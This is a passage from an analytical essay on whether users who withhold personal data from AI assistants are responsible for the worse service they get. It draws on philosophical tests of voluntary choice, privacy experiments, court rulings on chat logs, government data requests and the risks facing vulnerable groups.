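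OpenAI launched a separate version of its chatbot for teenagers in August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically moves users to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI says the purpose is to protect teenagers better, and that this version may reduce content such as graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay, and material that promotes extreme dieting. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the chatbot must also avoid romantic language and implying that it has feelings. An adult moved there by mistake does get one benefit, because OpenAI shows no ads in these accounts.

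To get out, she has to pass Persona's check, which in some countries can require both a selfie and a government ID. OpenAI says Persona deletes them within seven days. Once she has verified her age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account. So a user who doesn't want the company to guess her age from her behaviour can stop it by disclosing more about herself than she had before.

The news site Android Authority reported in January 2026 that OpenAI would treat users as under 18 when it couldn't tell their age. This is a precaution more than an inference, since OpenAI can give a user the version for minors without believing she is one. The order of tests matters here because an adult gets the restricted version only if the provider is unsure of her age and also restricts users whose age is uncertain.

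In most places she can keep using the teenagers' version for as long as she likes. But OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that the law in some locations requires users to prove their age before they can continue. In Italy, OpenAI deactivates accounts that miss the deadline. A user can recover her account through a check by the payments company Stripe, but she has to verify again with Persona to lift the teenage restrictions.

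Anthropic admits only adults to its consumer chatbot. *Age assurance on Claude* states that the company disables the accounts of users it suspects are under 18 and restores them if the users pass a check by Yoti, a verification company. Users can take a selfie from which Yoti estimates their age, upload an ID, or share an "over 18" confirmation from Yoti's app. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. In some American states, the law also requires app stores to send Anthropic users' ages. If a store has an adult's age wrong, Anthropic can't correct it and refers the user to the store's support team.

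Identity checks protect against misuse. Anthropic says it uses them to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. OpenAI restricts some cybersecurity capabilities to people in its Trusted Access programs, and the trade publication Biometric Update reports that individuals must pass a government ID check to join. The check helps OpenAI judge whether an account belongs to a real person doing legitimate security work. Everyone else gets standard access. OpenAI also checks organisations that build on its models, and Biometric Update quotes its explanation that "a small minority of developers" deliberately break its usage policies.

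An imposed limit can still be justified. If adults could escape an age limit without proof, so could many 15-year-olds, and the limit would protect few of them. A fairer test of such a limit is whether less revealing proof would serve the same purpose. Anthropic's arrangement suggests that it would for age, because a selfie and a pass result don't give the company a name or address. An ID check to catch repeat offenders is harder to make less revealing, because the provider needs to recognise the same person when she comes back.

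Ana may be able to lift the restriction without telling anyone where she lives. OpenAI requires the photo of her ID to show her full name, date of birth and picture, and lets her cover the ID number. Her address isn't on the list of things that must be visible, so she may be able to cover that too. She would still have to trust Persona with the rest.

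## Testing whether the nondisclosure was chosen

If Ana can cover the address on the photo of her ID, she has a way to lift one of the restrictions on her account. If she decides not to risk it, has she chosen that part of her loss? Philosophers have proposed several tests for when a person has chosen a bad result, but most of them have problems when the choice is to withhold data.

### Foreseeing, avoiding and influencing a loss

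The simplest test is whether the person could reasonably have foreseen the loss as a possible result of her choices. If she could, the loss is option luck, and otherwise it is brute luck. Vallentyne (2002), in *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*, gives a counterexample. Two travellers in a storm can each stop or go on, and each knows that the chance of being struck by lightning is the same either way. Both stop, and lightning strikes one of them. She foresaw the risk and made a fully informed choice, but her choice could not change the risk, so her injury is as much brute luck as if she had had no choice.

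A provider relies on the foreseeability test when it defends worse service by pointing to a notice that some features need a full profile. Ana and Ben both read the notice, so both foresaw the loss. The test therefore gives the same result for Ana, who is hiding from a violent man, and Ben, who dislikes being profiled.

Vallentyne's next test is whether the person could have avoided the possibility of the loss. This handles the lightning case, but taken literally it is too strict. A traveller could avoid most lightning by lying on the ground whenever she was outdoors, and Ana could avoid her loss by typing in her address. So the test has to be whether the person could *reasonably* have avoided the loss. Vallentyne leaves open whether a reasonable option has to be the best one for the person or only good enough. The difference matters in Cara's case. If telling the assistant about her illness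 would leave her slightly better off on average but risk her job, disclosing could be her best option and still not be good enough to demand of her.

Whether someone could have avoided an outcome depends on the options she has had throughout her life, not just at the last moment. Someone whose loan shark is about to break her legs can't avoid it now, but she could have avoided borrowing from him. Suppose Cara turned down a private account with the assistant and instead uses one that her employer can read, though the private one was just as easy to get. She can't safely mention her illness today, but she could have if she had chosen the private account.

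Adding "reasonably" makes the test count some freely chosen outcomes as brute luck. Vallentyne imagines a woman who can either get an education and have a wonderful life or become a drug addict and have a terrible one. Only the education is reasonable, so she could not reasonably have avoided the wonderful life, and the test counts it as brute luck even though she freely chose it. Similarly, if it would be unreasonable for a user to withhold any data, then she could not reasonably have avoided the good service she gets by sharing, and her 90 points are brute luck. An egalitarian who wants to even out brute luck would then have to treat sharers' good service as an undeserved windfall.

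People can also influence a risk without being able to avoid it. Someone who must choose between a 99% and a 1% chance of winning can't rule out losing, but if she takes the 1% chance and loses, it would be odd to call that pure bad luck. Cara can lower the chance that her employer finds out by using her own phone, and Ana can give her city and withhold her street. Vallentyne warns against treating any influence at all as full responsibility. If one option gives a 50% chance of winning and the other 50.00001%, so small a difference can't make the chooser fully responsible for the result. Responsibility should come in degrees, but he doubts anyone has a good way to measure them.

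Vallentyne's last amendment is about what people know. Smith and Jones face the same two options, and both reasonably believe that each is worth 60. In fact one is worth 100 and the other nothing. Smith happens to pick the first and Jones the second. Jones could have avoided her result by picking the first, but she had no way of knowing that. Vallentyne therefore counts a result as brute luck to the extent that the person could not *deliberately* have influenced it. Smith's extra 40 and Jones's missing 60 are both brute luck, and evening them out leaves each with 50.

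This version is the most useful for withheld data, because providers rarely explain everything they do when a profile is blank. Missing information accounts for only 12 of the 24 points Ben loses. If nobody told him that a blank profile would also bring shorter answers and block file uploads, he could reasonably have expected a score of 78, and the further fall to 66 is brute luck even though he chose to withhold his data.

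Vallentyne concludes that justice doesn't depend on the line between the two kinds of luck. In his view, it requires people to start life with equally valuable opportunities, and to be compensated for later bad luck only where the compensation makes those opportunities more valuable. But a provider that says its users chose worse service still needs to explain what counts as choosing.

### Acting because nothing else is acceptable

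In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), the philosopher Serena Olsaretti calls a choice non-voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. The standard of acceptability is objective, and Olsaretti suggests well-being. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Colburn (2008) illustrates the need for an objective standard with a party guest who believes that champagne is the only acceptable drink. If acceptability depended on his opinion, he would never be responsible for drinking champagne.

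Olsaretti separates voluntariness from freedom with two examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She wants to leave but stays because she would die on the way. She is free to go because nobody is stopping her, but she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a wire fence she can't get through. She isn't free to go, but she stays voluntarily because she is happy there and has no wish to leave.

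Ana is like Daisy. She is free to enter her address, but she leaves the box blank because she can't accept what might happen if she filled it in. So a provider that shows its users were free to choose their settings has not shown that they chose voluntarily.

Wendy's case complicates the distinction between chosen and forced nondisclosure. Suppose a man has only a digital ID, which Anthropic's identity check doesn't accept, and would have refused the check anyway. He can't disclose, so his nondisclosure is forced. It is also voluntary on Olsaretti's test, because the missing option is not his reason for withholding. "Forced" describes the options a person has, while "voluntary" describes her motives. It is better for a provider to start with options, since it controls many of them and can't observe its users' motives.

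A person may also have more than one reason for withholding data. Suppose Ana hates profiling as much as Ben does, and would have withheld her address even if she were in no danger. Colburn calls an act non-voluntary only if the lack of acceptable alternatives is the person's *only* reason for it. On this definition, Ana withholds voluntarily if her principles would have been enough by themselves, so she loses her excuse. This result has some merit, because the danger hasn't deprived her of any service she would otherwise have had. But to apply the test, a provider would need to know what Ana would have done if her former partner posed no danger, and Ana may not know that herself.

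Colburn also counts an alternative as unacceptable only if it would do serious damage, more than anyone could reasonably expect the person to bear. It must be that bad in itself, not just much worse than some other option. A minor embarrassment would not excuse Cara, but losing her job might.

One of Colburn's refinements works badly for data. He argues that an alcoholic who gives up drinking to avoid an early death still does so voluntarily, because what matters is the choice he faces now, and one more drink probably wouldn't kill him. Much of the harm from disclosure builds up in the same way. A single question about Cara's symptoms reveals little, but a year of questions would reveal her illness to her employer. If each refusal is judged only by the harm of that one disclosure, every refusal counts as voluntary, even though Cara is trying to avoid the cumulative harm.

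### Mistaken fears and other people's safety

On Olsaretti's account, as Colburn develops it, a person can act non-voluntarily even when she has a good alternative, if she doesn't know about it. A robber points a gun at Hilda, a bank manager, who opens the safe because she believes she will otherwise die. The gun is empty, so she could safely have refused, but she still acts non-voluntarily. Grace, another manager, has heard about this and assumes that the gun is still empty when the robber comes for her. She opens the safe anyway, because she dislikes her employers. She acts voluntarily, even though the gun is now loaded and she could not safely have refused.

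Suppose a woman in Ana's position doesn't know that her former partner has died. She could safely disclose her address, but like Hilda she withholds it because she believes she can't. It would be perverse to tell her that she chose worse service. Vallentyne's last test gives the same result, because she had no reason to believe that disclosure was safe and so couldn't have deliberately made use of that safety. An acceptable way to disclose should therefore count as an option only if the person could reasonably have known it was acceptable.

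Colburn goes further and says that a person's choice is non-voluntary even if her ignorance is her own fault, though others may blame her separately for not finding out. Suppose a user withholds data because she believes the assistant shows her chats to her employer, and she has ignored three clear notices that it doesn't. For Colburn, she withholds non-voluntarily, but on a test of what she could reasonably have known, she had an acceptable option. The second answer seems better for deciding who should bear the consequences, at least if the notices were true and easy to understand. If they were vague, the provider caused her mistake and can't use it against her.

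A false belief about the facts is different from an unusual view of what is bearable. The champagne drinker knows which drinks are on the table but judges them by a standard that nobody else has to accept. A user who wrongly thinks her chats go to her employer is mistaken about the facts, unlike one who knows exactly where they go but considers any profile of her intolerable.

Colburn also counts serious harm to people whose well-being the chooser treats as her own, so a mother who hides her address to keep her son safe is in the same position as Ana. He does not count moral reasons. In his example, Carlos will starve unless he either takes a farm job that exposes him to dangerous pesticides or grows coca for the drug trade in decent conditions. Carlos refuses to grow coca because he thinks it wrong. Colburn concludes that Carlos takes the farm job voluntarily, because otherwise we couldn't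 praise him for it.

By that reasoning, a teacher who won't give an assistant her pupils' records withholds voluntarily, even if she could never accept betraying their trust. Olsaretti (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, accepts Colburn's point about beliefs but not this one. She argues that the moral character of a person's options can affect whether they choose voluntarily.

The disagreement matters less than it seems, because Colburn doesn't think Carlos must simply put up with his working conditions. Non-voluntariness is one excuse among several. Colburn gives the example of a man who ruins his watch while saving a drowning baby. We might owe the man a new watch whether or not he jumped in voluntarily, because people shouldn't lose out by doing what morality requires. The teacher could claim better service on the same ground, so a provider can't assume that she must bear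 the loss just because she withheld data voluntarily.

### Why a reasonable option should matter

Most of these tests excuse Ana because she had no reasonable way to disclose. Hyams (2019), in *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*, asks why that should excuse anyone. He first gives examples that make the condition attractive. In one, a woman lives in a county with rare earthquakes, and moving somewhere safer would be very expensive. She stays, and an earthquake destroys her house. It seems wrong to refuse her help because she chose to stay. Many luck egalitarians avoid that result by holding people responsible for the outcomes of risky choices only when they had reasonable options. Hyams argues that unless they can explain why the options matter, they have only adjusted the theory to fit their intuitions. He considers three explanations and rejects them all.

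One is that when a person has no reasonable alternative, what happens isn't really that person's own doing. Hyams replies with a kind of case that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt invented. Someone stands ready to force a man to do something, but never has to, because the man decides to do it himself. Many philosophers think the man is responsible for it, although he could not have done anything else. If so, an act can be a person's own doing even if that person had no alternative, let alone a reasonable one. Some defenders answer that the man kept a little freedom, since he could at least have made the other person force him. Hyams points out that this is much less than a reasonable alternative. Ana did weigh the risks and decide to withhold, so it is hard to deny that the decision was hers.

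Olsaretti offers another explanation, that a choice isn't voluntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. Hyams objects that she shaped her concept of voluntariness to fit her judgements about who should bear which burdens, so the concept can't justify those judgements. He adds that her account gives the wrong result in the earthquake case. The woman stayed because she thought staying was a fairly good option, so her choice was voluntary by Olsaretti's account, but we still want to help her.

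The last explanation is that people have a claim to a reasonable option, and that someone who was denied it shouldn't bear the consequences of choosing without it. Philosophers disagree about what the claim covers. Michael Otsuka thinks it covers a safe option good enough that nobody could reasonably prefer the risky one. Zofia Stemplowska weighs the interests of the person who needs protection and those of the people who would pay for it. Hyams objects with an example from Richard Arneson, in which rain spoils the picnic of a man who had no umbrella available but was determined not to take one anyway. Lacking the umbrella made no difference to him, so it can't strengthen his claim to compensation. Likewise, if the provider never offered a way to disclose data with protection from profiling by anyone else, but Ben wouldn't have used it, he can't complain that it was missing.

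The best reply is to accept the point about the umbrella and excuse only people who would have taken the reasonable option if it had been available. Hyams answers that there are many possible reasonable options. A person might have taken some and refused others, so there is no definite answer about what she would have done.

That answer is weaker for data than for umbrellas, because the provider decides which ways of disclosing exist. Stemplowska's version of the claim suggests asking about the safest way the provider could have offered without burdening other users more than it was worth. For Ana, that might be an assistant that uses her address on her own phone and never stores it elsewhere. The provider can build that option and see who uses it. This doesn't give luck egalitarians the general justification that Hyams wants, but it gives a provider a reason to treat Ana and Ben differently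 if she would use the option and he would not.

If luck egalitarians can't justify the reasonableness condition, Hyams leaves them two options. They could hold people responsible for all their risky choices except coerced ones, or they could stop using choice to justify losses. The first might leave even Ana with her whole loss. Her former partner threatens her, but he wants her address, so his threats aren't meant to make her withhold it. The second would remove the usual defence of Ben's loss as well. A provider that wants to say that Ben chose his loss, without saying the same of Ana, needs the reasonableness condition as much as luck egalitarians do.

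### How much people know when they choose

If a choice counts only when the person could reasonably have known what it involved, it matters how much people know when they decide about their data. Three experiments are relevant, though none involved anyone in danger.

Cofone, in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), tested whether people want more information before they decide. He offered 357 Americans a $5 Starbucks voucher, or $7 if a website could publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose at once, or a week later after an email with details about the website. Everyone got the voucher at the same time. One group lost $1 by waiting, and another lost $1 by deciding at once:

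| | Chose $2 less and privacy at once | Chose publication at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting costs $1 | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Deciding at once costs $1 | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Cofone concludes that people are uncertain about what will happen to their data and want to keep their options open. His main evidence is the jump from 21.8% to 60.8%. But people in the last group got a dollar more by waiting, whichever voucher they wanted, so even someone with no interest in the website had a reason to wait. A better measure of the demand for information is the 14.4% who gave up a dollar to decide later. A smaller share of people waited when it cost them a dollar, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Few people will pay to learn more about a harmless disclosure, and the experiment didn't test whether they would pay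 when the stakes are high.

Some people avoid learning how their choices affect their privacy. Svirsky (2022), in *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, found that people who would pay nearly an hour's wages for privacy also gave their data away for small bonuses when they could avoid seeing the effect on their privacy. In an earlier working paper by Svirsky, 67% of participants who had to choose directly between 50 cents and keeping their Facebook profile from the researcher kept it private. Another group had to click to find out whether privacy would cost them 50 cents or nothing, and only 40% of that group turned down the money to protect their profiles. When both options were sums of money, people didn't avoid the information in this way.

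These participants can't blame their ignorance on bad luck, because they could have found the answer with one click. Avoiding it also led them to share data rather than withhold it. Someone who refuses to share after seeing the trade-off has probably made a more informed choice than many of the people who agree.

The experiment closest to the problem of worse service comes from *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026). In it, 610 people chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and one personalised by an AI, worth 35, with 50 coins to the dollar. To get the personalised basket, participants had to give the AI three facts about themselves, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and raise a later price by 30 coins. Some shared their gender, age and income range, and others shared measures of their attitudes to risk, waiting and generosity. A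 comparison group gave the AI the same demographic facts, but a lottery, rather than a leak, decided who paid the extra 30 coins. Half of the participants knew that the chance of paying was 30%, and the rest knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

| Share choosing the personalised basket | Chance known to be 30% | Chance between 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Surcharge by lottery | about 50% | 56% |
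| Leak of attitudes | about 50% | 42% |
| Leak of gender, age and income | about 50% | 34% |

The threat of a leak put many people off when the risk was vague but made no difference when the risk was known. A dislike of unclear odds can't explain this alone, since the odds were just as unclear in the lottery. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people in the leak groups assumed the worst about the odds and also cared about a breach of trust. If we count only coins, the personalised basket was worth 26 coins on average at a 30% risk, and at least as much as the standard one even at 50%.

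Users of real assistants rarely see a figure for the risk of a leak, so they are closer to the right-hand column. Some of them may withhold because they overestimate the danger, as Hilda did. It is hard to defend calling the resulting loss their own choice when the provider could have given them a better estimate and didn't.

In a second round, participants could also bid for a label that guaranteed no leak and was worth at most 15 coins. People who had shared their data in the first round bid an average of 17.7, and people who had withheld it bid 13.6, so even the withholders were willing to pay nearly the full value of a safe way to share. In the second round, 80% of those who got the label chose the personalised basket, compared with 43% of the others. That gap is partly due to who bid the most. The sums were also tiny, and the leaked facts went only to an algorithm, so the results are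 weak evidence of what Ana would do.

### Splitting the loss

Vallentyne wanted responsibility to come in degrees, and a simple calculation offers one way to measure them. Suppose the harm a person should expect from disclosing can be put on the same 100-point scale as the service. Ana's expected harm is 50 points, Ben's is 1 and Cara's is 15. Each would get 90 minus that harm by disclosing, or 66 by withholding. The unavoidable part of the 24-point loss from withholding is the difference between 90 and the value of the person's best option. The rest is chosen, because the person could have avoided it by taking that option.

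unavoidable loss = 90 − max(66, 90 − expected harm)

chosen loss = max(66, 90 − expected harm) − 66

| | Value of disclosing | Best option | Unavoidable | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | Withhold (66) | 24 | 0 |
| Ben | 89 | Disclose (89) | 1 | 23 |
| Cara | 75 | Disclose (75) | 15 | 9 |

Ben's 1 point stands for the small chance that a leak would do him some practical harm. It leaves out his dislike of being profiled, because whether he should get anything for that dislike is a separate question.

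Cara's loss is partly chosen and partly unavoidable, and a slightly greater danger would move only a little of it from the chosen part to the unavoidable part. Once the expected harm reaches 24, withholding is at least as good as disclosing and none of the loss is chosen. A yes-or-no test would have to either excuse her whole loss or hold her responsible for all of it, and a tiny change in the danger could switch the result.

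A new option can also change the split. Suppose the provider lets Ana give her city without her street, which raises her service to 76 with an expected harm of 2. Her best option is now worth 74, so only 16 points of her loss are unavoidable. If she still withholds everything, the other 8 are chosen. By adding safer ways to disclose, a provider can improve its service to people like Ana and strengthen its case for giving worse service to those who decline them.

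The calculation assumes that people know the scores. If Ben reasonably expected 78 without his data, he chose to lose 11 points (from 89 to 78), and the 12 he didn't expect are brute luck. Cara may not know her own risk either. If she can tell only that the expected harm is between 5 and 30, the chosen part of her loss could be anything from 19 points to none.

Expected values also don't show how bad the worst outcome is. Cara's 15 points could be a certain but mild embarrassment, or a 0.3% chance of a 5,000-point disaster. Under the calculation, she should disclose in both cases. Many sensible people would accept the embarrassment but refuse the risk of disaster, especially if it came back every year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 3%.

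Vallentyne raises the same problem about using expected values to compare people's opportunities. He leaves room for a rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or even one that counts only the worst outcome. Counting only the worst outcome won't work here, because almost any disclosure has some remote chance of ending in disaster, so Ben's whole loss would become unavoidable along with Ana's. A more moderate rule would give extra weight to outcomes such as violence, which better restaurant recommendations could not make up for. How much extra weight to give them is a moral judgement, and that judgement could move most of Cara's 9 chosen points into the unavoidable part without any change in the facts.

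## People for whom disclosure is unsafe

The expected harms of 50 points for Ana and 15 for Cara are invented. A realistic estimate depends on who could get hold of what a person tells an AI service, and what they would do with it. A court or government agency can demand the provider's records. A partner or employer can look at the person's phone or account. Records can leak, and the provider can report a user to the authorities.

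### Court orders and government requests

OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. In May 2025 an American magistrate judge, Ona Wang, suspended that practice in a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other news organisations had brought against OpenAI. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of the evidence. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that OpenAI had to keep temporary chats too. If a woman used a temporary chat that June to ask how to leave her husband, OpenAI stored it despite her sensible precaution.

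OpenAI's chief operating officer explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) that the order covered the free service and the ordinary paid plans, but exempted the Enterprise and Edu versions and business customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing any of their data. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but a month later the company was still holding some data from April to September.

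In the same litigation, the news organisations also won access to a sample of chats. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for 20 million of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and a protective order limits how the other side can use the logs. The risk to any one user is small, but if Ana had described her violent ex, her two-year-old and her job at the only pharmacy in a small town, someone who knew her could recognise her without a name.

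Stein gave these users' privacy less weight than the privacy of people whose phone calls were secretly recorded, partly because the users had voluntarily given OpenAI their data. That reasoning gives a cautious person another reason to withhold data, since sharing it can weaken her claim to privacy later.

Conversations with a lawyer usually have much stronger legal protection than conversations with an AI. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, used Claude to work out his defence, and federal agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to pass users' data to third parties, including regulators. Heppner had also used Claude without his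 lawyers' direction. Even facts his lawyers had told him in confidence lost their protection once he typed them into Claude.

Other courts may decide differently. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*, another ruling, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, protected legal preparation done with AI. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue that Rakoff's decision is flawed and threatens access to legal help through AI. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege. Someone who speaks little English and can't afford a lawyer may depend on AI for both translation and legal advice.

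National Law Review's *Think Your AI Chats Are Private?* (2026) warns that neither paying for a plan nor changing privacy settings necessarily protects a chat. Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds AI Communications Are Not Protected By Privilege* predicts that courts will treat specialist legal AI services differently because their contracts promise confidentiality, but those services are designed for legal professionals.

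Private opponents in a lawsuit can also request chats, and OpenAI (2026) explains how to serve it with a civil subpoena. Ana's former partner could try this in a custody dispute. He would have to go through a California court and identify her account, for instance by her email address, which he may well know. OpenAI says it may object if he hasn't first tried to get the chats from Ana through the normal exchange of evidence. It also says it will notify users before disclosure where it legally and appropriately can. With notice, Ana could fight the request if she could afford a lawyer.

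Government requests are still rare but have grown quickly. The figures come from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025, and from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*:

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the content of chats | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| For other account data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received, affecting 84 accounts. Deleting chats may not protect users from such requests. Anthropic notes that an American agency can ask it to preserve a user's data for 90 days, even before the agency demands that data.

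Governments can also reuse data that people gave them for another purpose. In April 2025 the American tax authority agreed to share some taxpayers' addresses with immigration officials. That summer, the agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, gave immigration officials access to enrollees' personal details. Both arrangements led to lawsuits. A migrant deciding what to tell an assistant therefore has to consider both what the provider promises today and what a government could later make it do.

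### Phones, accounts and employers

The agents found Heppner's chats when they searched his home, so nobody had to ask Anthropic for them. A violent partner who knows the passcode to a woman's phone can read her chat history without a warrant. If memory is on, he can also ask the assistant what it has stored about her, and a stored fact can appear in an answer while he is looking over her shoulder.

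The danger to Cara comes from her employer. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt from the 2025 order, so an employee's questions about her illness were safer from the newspapers' lawyers there than on a personal account. But as Lightcap explains, the employer's administrators control how long those versions keep chats.

### Leaks and reports to the authorities

Age and identity checks create records that are especially useful to a stalker. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs through a company that handled its customer service. Some users had sent their IDs to appeal decisions about their age. Ana could cover her address on the photo she sends to Persona, but her name, face and date of birth would still help anyone looking for her.

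A provider may also deliberately let outsiders see chats. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Even if they are right, a reviewer is very unlikely to know the user. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in another privacy case, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had agreed to terms under which it may disclose prompts to third parties. If courts accept that argument, a user who wants to keep her legal claims may have to withhold information.

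Providers report some users without being asked. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes them to the police. OpenAI files a report when it finds sexual abuse material or a child in danger. The number of users reported is probably lower, because one person can be the subject of several reports. A report can include details of the child as well as the suspect, so a 16-year-old who wants advice about her own abuse may fear that the police will learn of it before she is ready.

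OpenAI's policy on government requests, in force since January 2026, also allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). Lawsuits give it a reason to disclose more often. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence over her conversations with ChatGPT.

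In December a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep those conversations sealed. According to HeadTopics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case*, she found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applied. That law restricts what companies may disclose about their users' messages. Few people would object to releasing a mass killer's chats, but if other courts decide that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, everyone else's chats will have less protection.

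### Four groups at risk

Undocumented migrants have reason to fear the government, and the risk of deportation is clearly serious enough to make disclosure an unacceptable option. In a 2023 survey of 3,358 immigrants by KFF, an American health-policy organisation, and the Los Angeles Times, about a quarter of those who were probably undocumented said they had avoided applying for help with food, housing or health care for fear of drawing attention to their status. An assistant can explain a rash or a school form without knowing a migrant's immigration status, but it needs to know how and when she arrived to give good advice on an asylum claim. She may be forced to withhold her status but free to share her diet, so a provider should judge the two facts separately.

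Survivors of partner abuse need to hide different facts at different times to stay safe. While Ana lived with her partner, he knew her address, but she had to hide her plan to leave. After she left, she had to hide her new address. An assistant that asks only once for permission to remember things would miss that change.

Survivors also withhold information from people who could help them. For *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (2020), Lippy and colleagues surveyed 2,462 survivors who had contacted a national hotline. Many American states require certain professionals to report abuse, and more than a third of the survivors had held back from seeking help because of such rules. Most of those whose disclosures had led to a report said the report made things worse. Survivors often feared the consequences of an official response, so a provider that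 promises to call the police in an emergency may deter some of the users it hopes to protect.

Where the law punishes gay or transgender people, a user can reveal that she is one without meaning to. If she asks for relationship advice without mentioning her partner's sex, she may get advice written for a straight couple, or the assistant may guess why she left it out. Schwartz and colleagues (2015) followed 707 men who have sex with men in a Nigerian HIV study, before and after a 2014 law increased the penalties they faced. The men reported fear of seeking health care at 25% of visits before the law and 38% after it, and avoiding care at 20% of visits before and 28% after. The study only included men who came to its clinics, so these figures probably miss some of the most frightened. Men who stay away risk going without HIV tests and treatment.

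People who seek an abortion where it is banned can often ask hypothetical questions, because the right advice depends on the number of weeks and the symptoms, not on a name. The riskiest disclosures may be to people they know. If/When/How, an American legal organisation, found 61 cases between 2000 and 2020 in which the authorities investigated or arrested people for ending their own pregnancy or helping someone else to. Its report *Self-Care, Criminalized* traced about two in five of the adult cases to health-care providers and about a quarter to acquaintances. The cases all predate the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to let states ban abortion. A user can't rely only on today's law, because an unforeseeable change like that one can turn a chat that was harmless when she typed it into evidence.

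None of these studies asked about AI assistants. People may tell a chatbot more than they tell a doctor because it can't look shocked, or less because it keeps a transcript. The evidence shows that fear keeps a substantial minority of people in these groups from getting help, but it doesn't show how many of them leave an AI assistant's profile blank.

A person in one of these groups may still withhold some facts by choice. A gay man in a hostile country, for example, may withhold his taste in music only because he dislikes profiling. The tests for whether withholding is chosen therefore apply separately to each fact, and to each route by which it could reach someone dangerous.

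### People who have nothing to disclose

Some people can't pass an identity check even if they want to. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have lost their papers while fleeing a war, or have a partner who keeps their passport locked away. A transgender woman may have a valid ID with an old name and photo, so using it reveals that she is transgender or makes the check fail.

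These people are forced to withhold data, but only the loss caused by the missing document counts as unavoidable. Someone without a passport can still tell the assistant where she lives and what she eats. In the example of Ana's 24 points, 4 came from an imposed limit. If the check controls only that limit, at most those 4 points count as unavoidable because she lacks papers.

How a person came to lack papers also matters if responsibility depends on the options they have had throughout their life. A stateless refugee never had a reasonable way to get a passport. A man who let his passport expire because he didn't want to fill in the form could have renewed it, though it would be harsh to hold that against him if a replacement takes three months and he needs the service tomorrow.

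A person may also lack the information. Someone adopted as a baby may not know whether heart disease runs in her family. She hasn't withheld anything, but a system that counts every blank as a refusal would treat her like Ben.

### Privacy tools as insurance

Dworkin's point about people who turn down affordable insurance could count against Ana. Her former partner's violence is brute luck, but if a cheap privacy tool would let her disclose safely and she chooses not to use it, the poor service she gets looks like the result of a gamble.

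Dworkin recognised that the argument has limits. A Mises Institute essay quotes him on people who develop handicaps "before they have either sufficient knowledge or funds to insure". Nobody can insure against something that has already happened, according to lecture notes from Pomona College. A user who typed her address into ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 can't buy protection for that chat now.

Privacy tools also differ from insurance in that they make a loss less likely but don't compensate people if it happens. A person's responsibility for a loss depends on how much they could have influenced the risk, so Ana bears little responsibility for her loss if she refuses a tool that barely lowers her risk.

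Whether it lowers her risk depends on where the danger comes from:

| Tool | If someone demands the provider's records | If someone has her phone | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat | Helps once the provider erases the chat, unless a court has ordered it to keep everything | Leaves no chat in her history | Free, but she must repeat the facts each time |
| Model on her own device | The provider has nothing to hand over | Can make things worse, because the facts are on the device | A capable device, some skill and usually weaker answers |
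| Encrypted processing | Little for the provider to hand over, if the system works as promised | No help if her chats stay on the phone | Depends on a provider offering it |

"Encrypted processing" covers two techniques. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but it is still far too slow for a large chatbot. The second, more practical technique decrypts data only inside isolated hardware that is meant to keep even the provider's staff out. Ordinary users can't check that the hardware does this, so they have to trust the company or the experts who inspect it.

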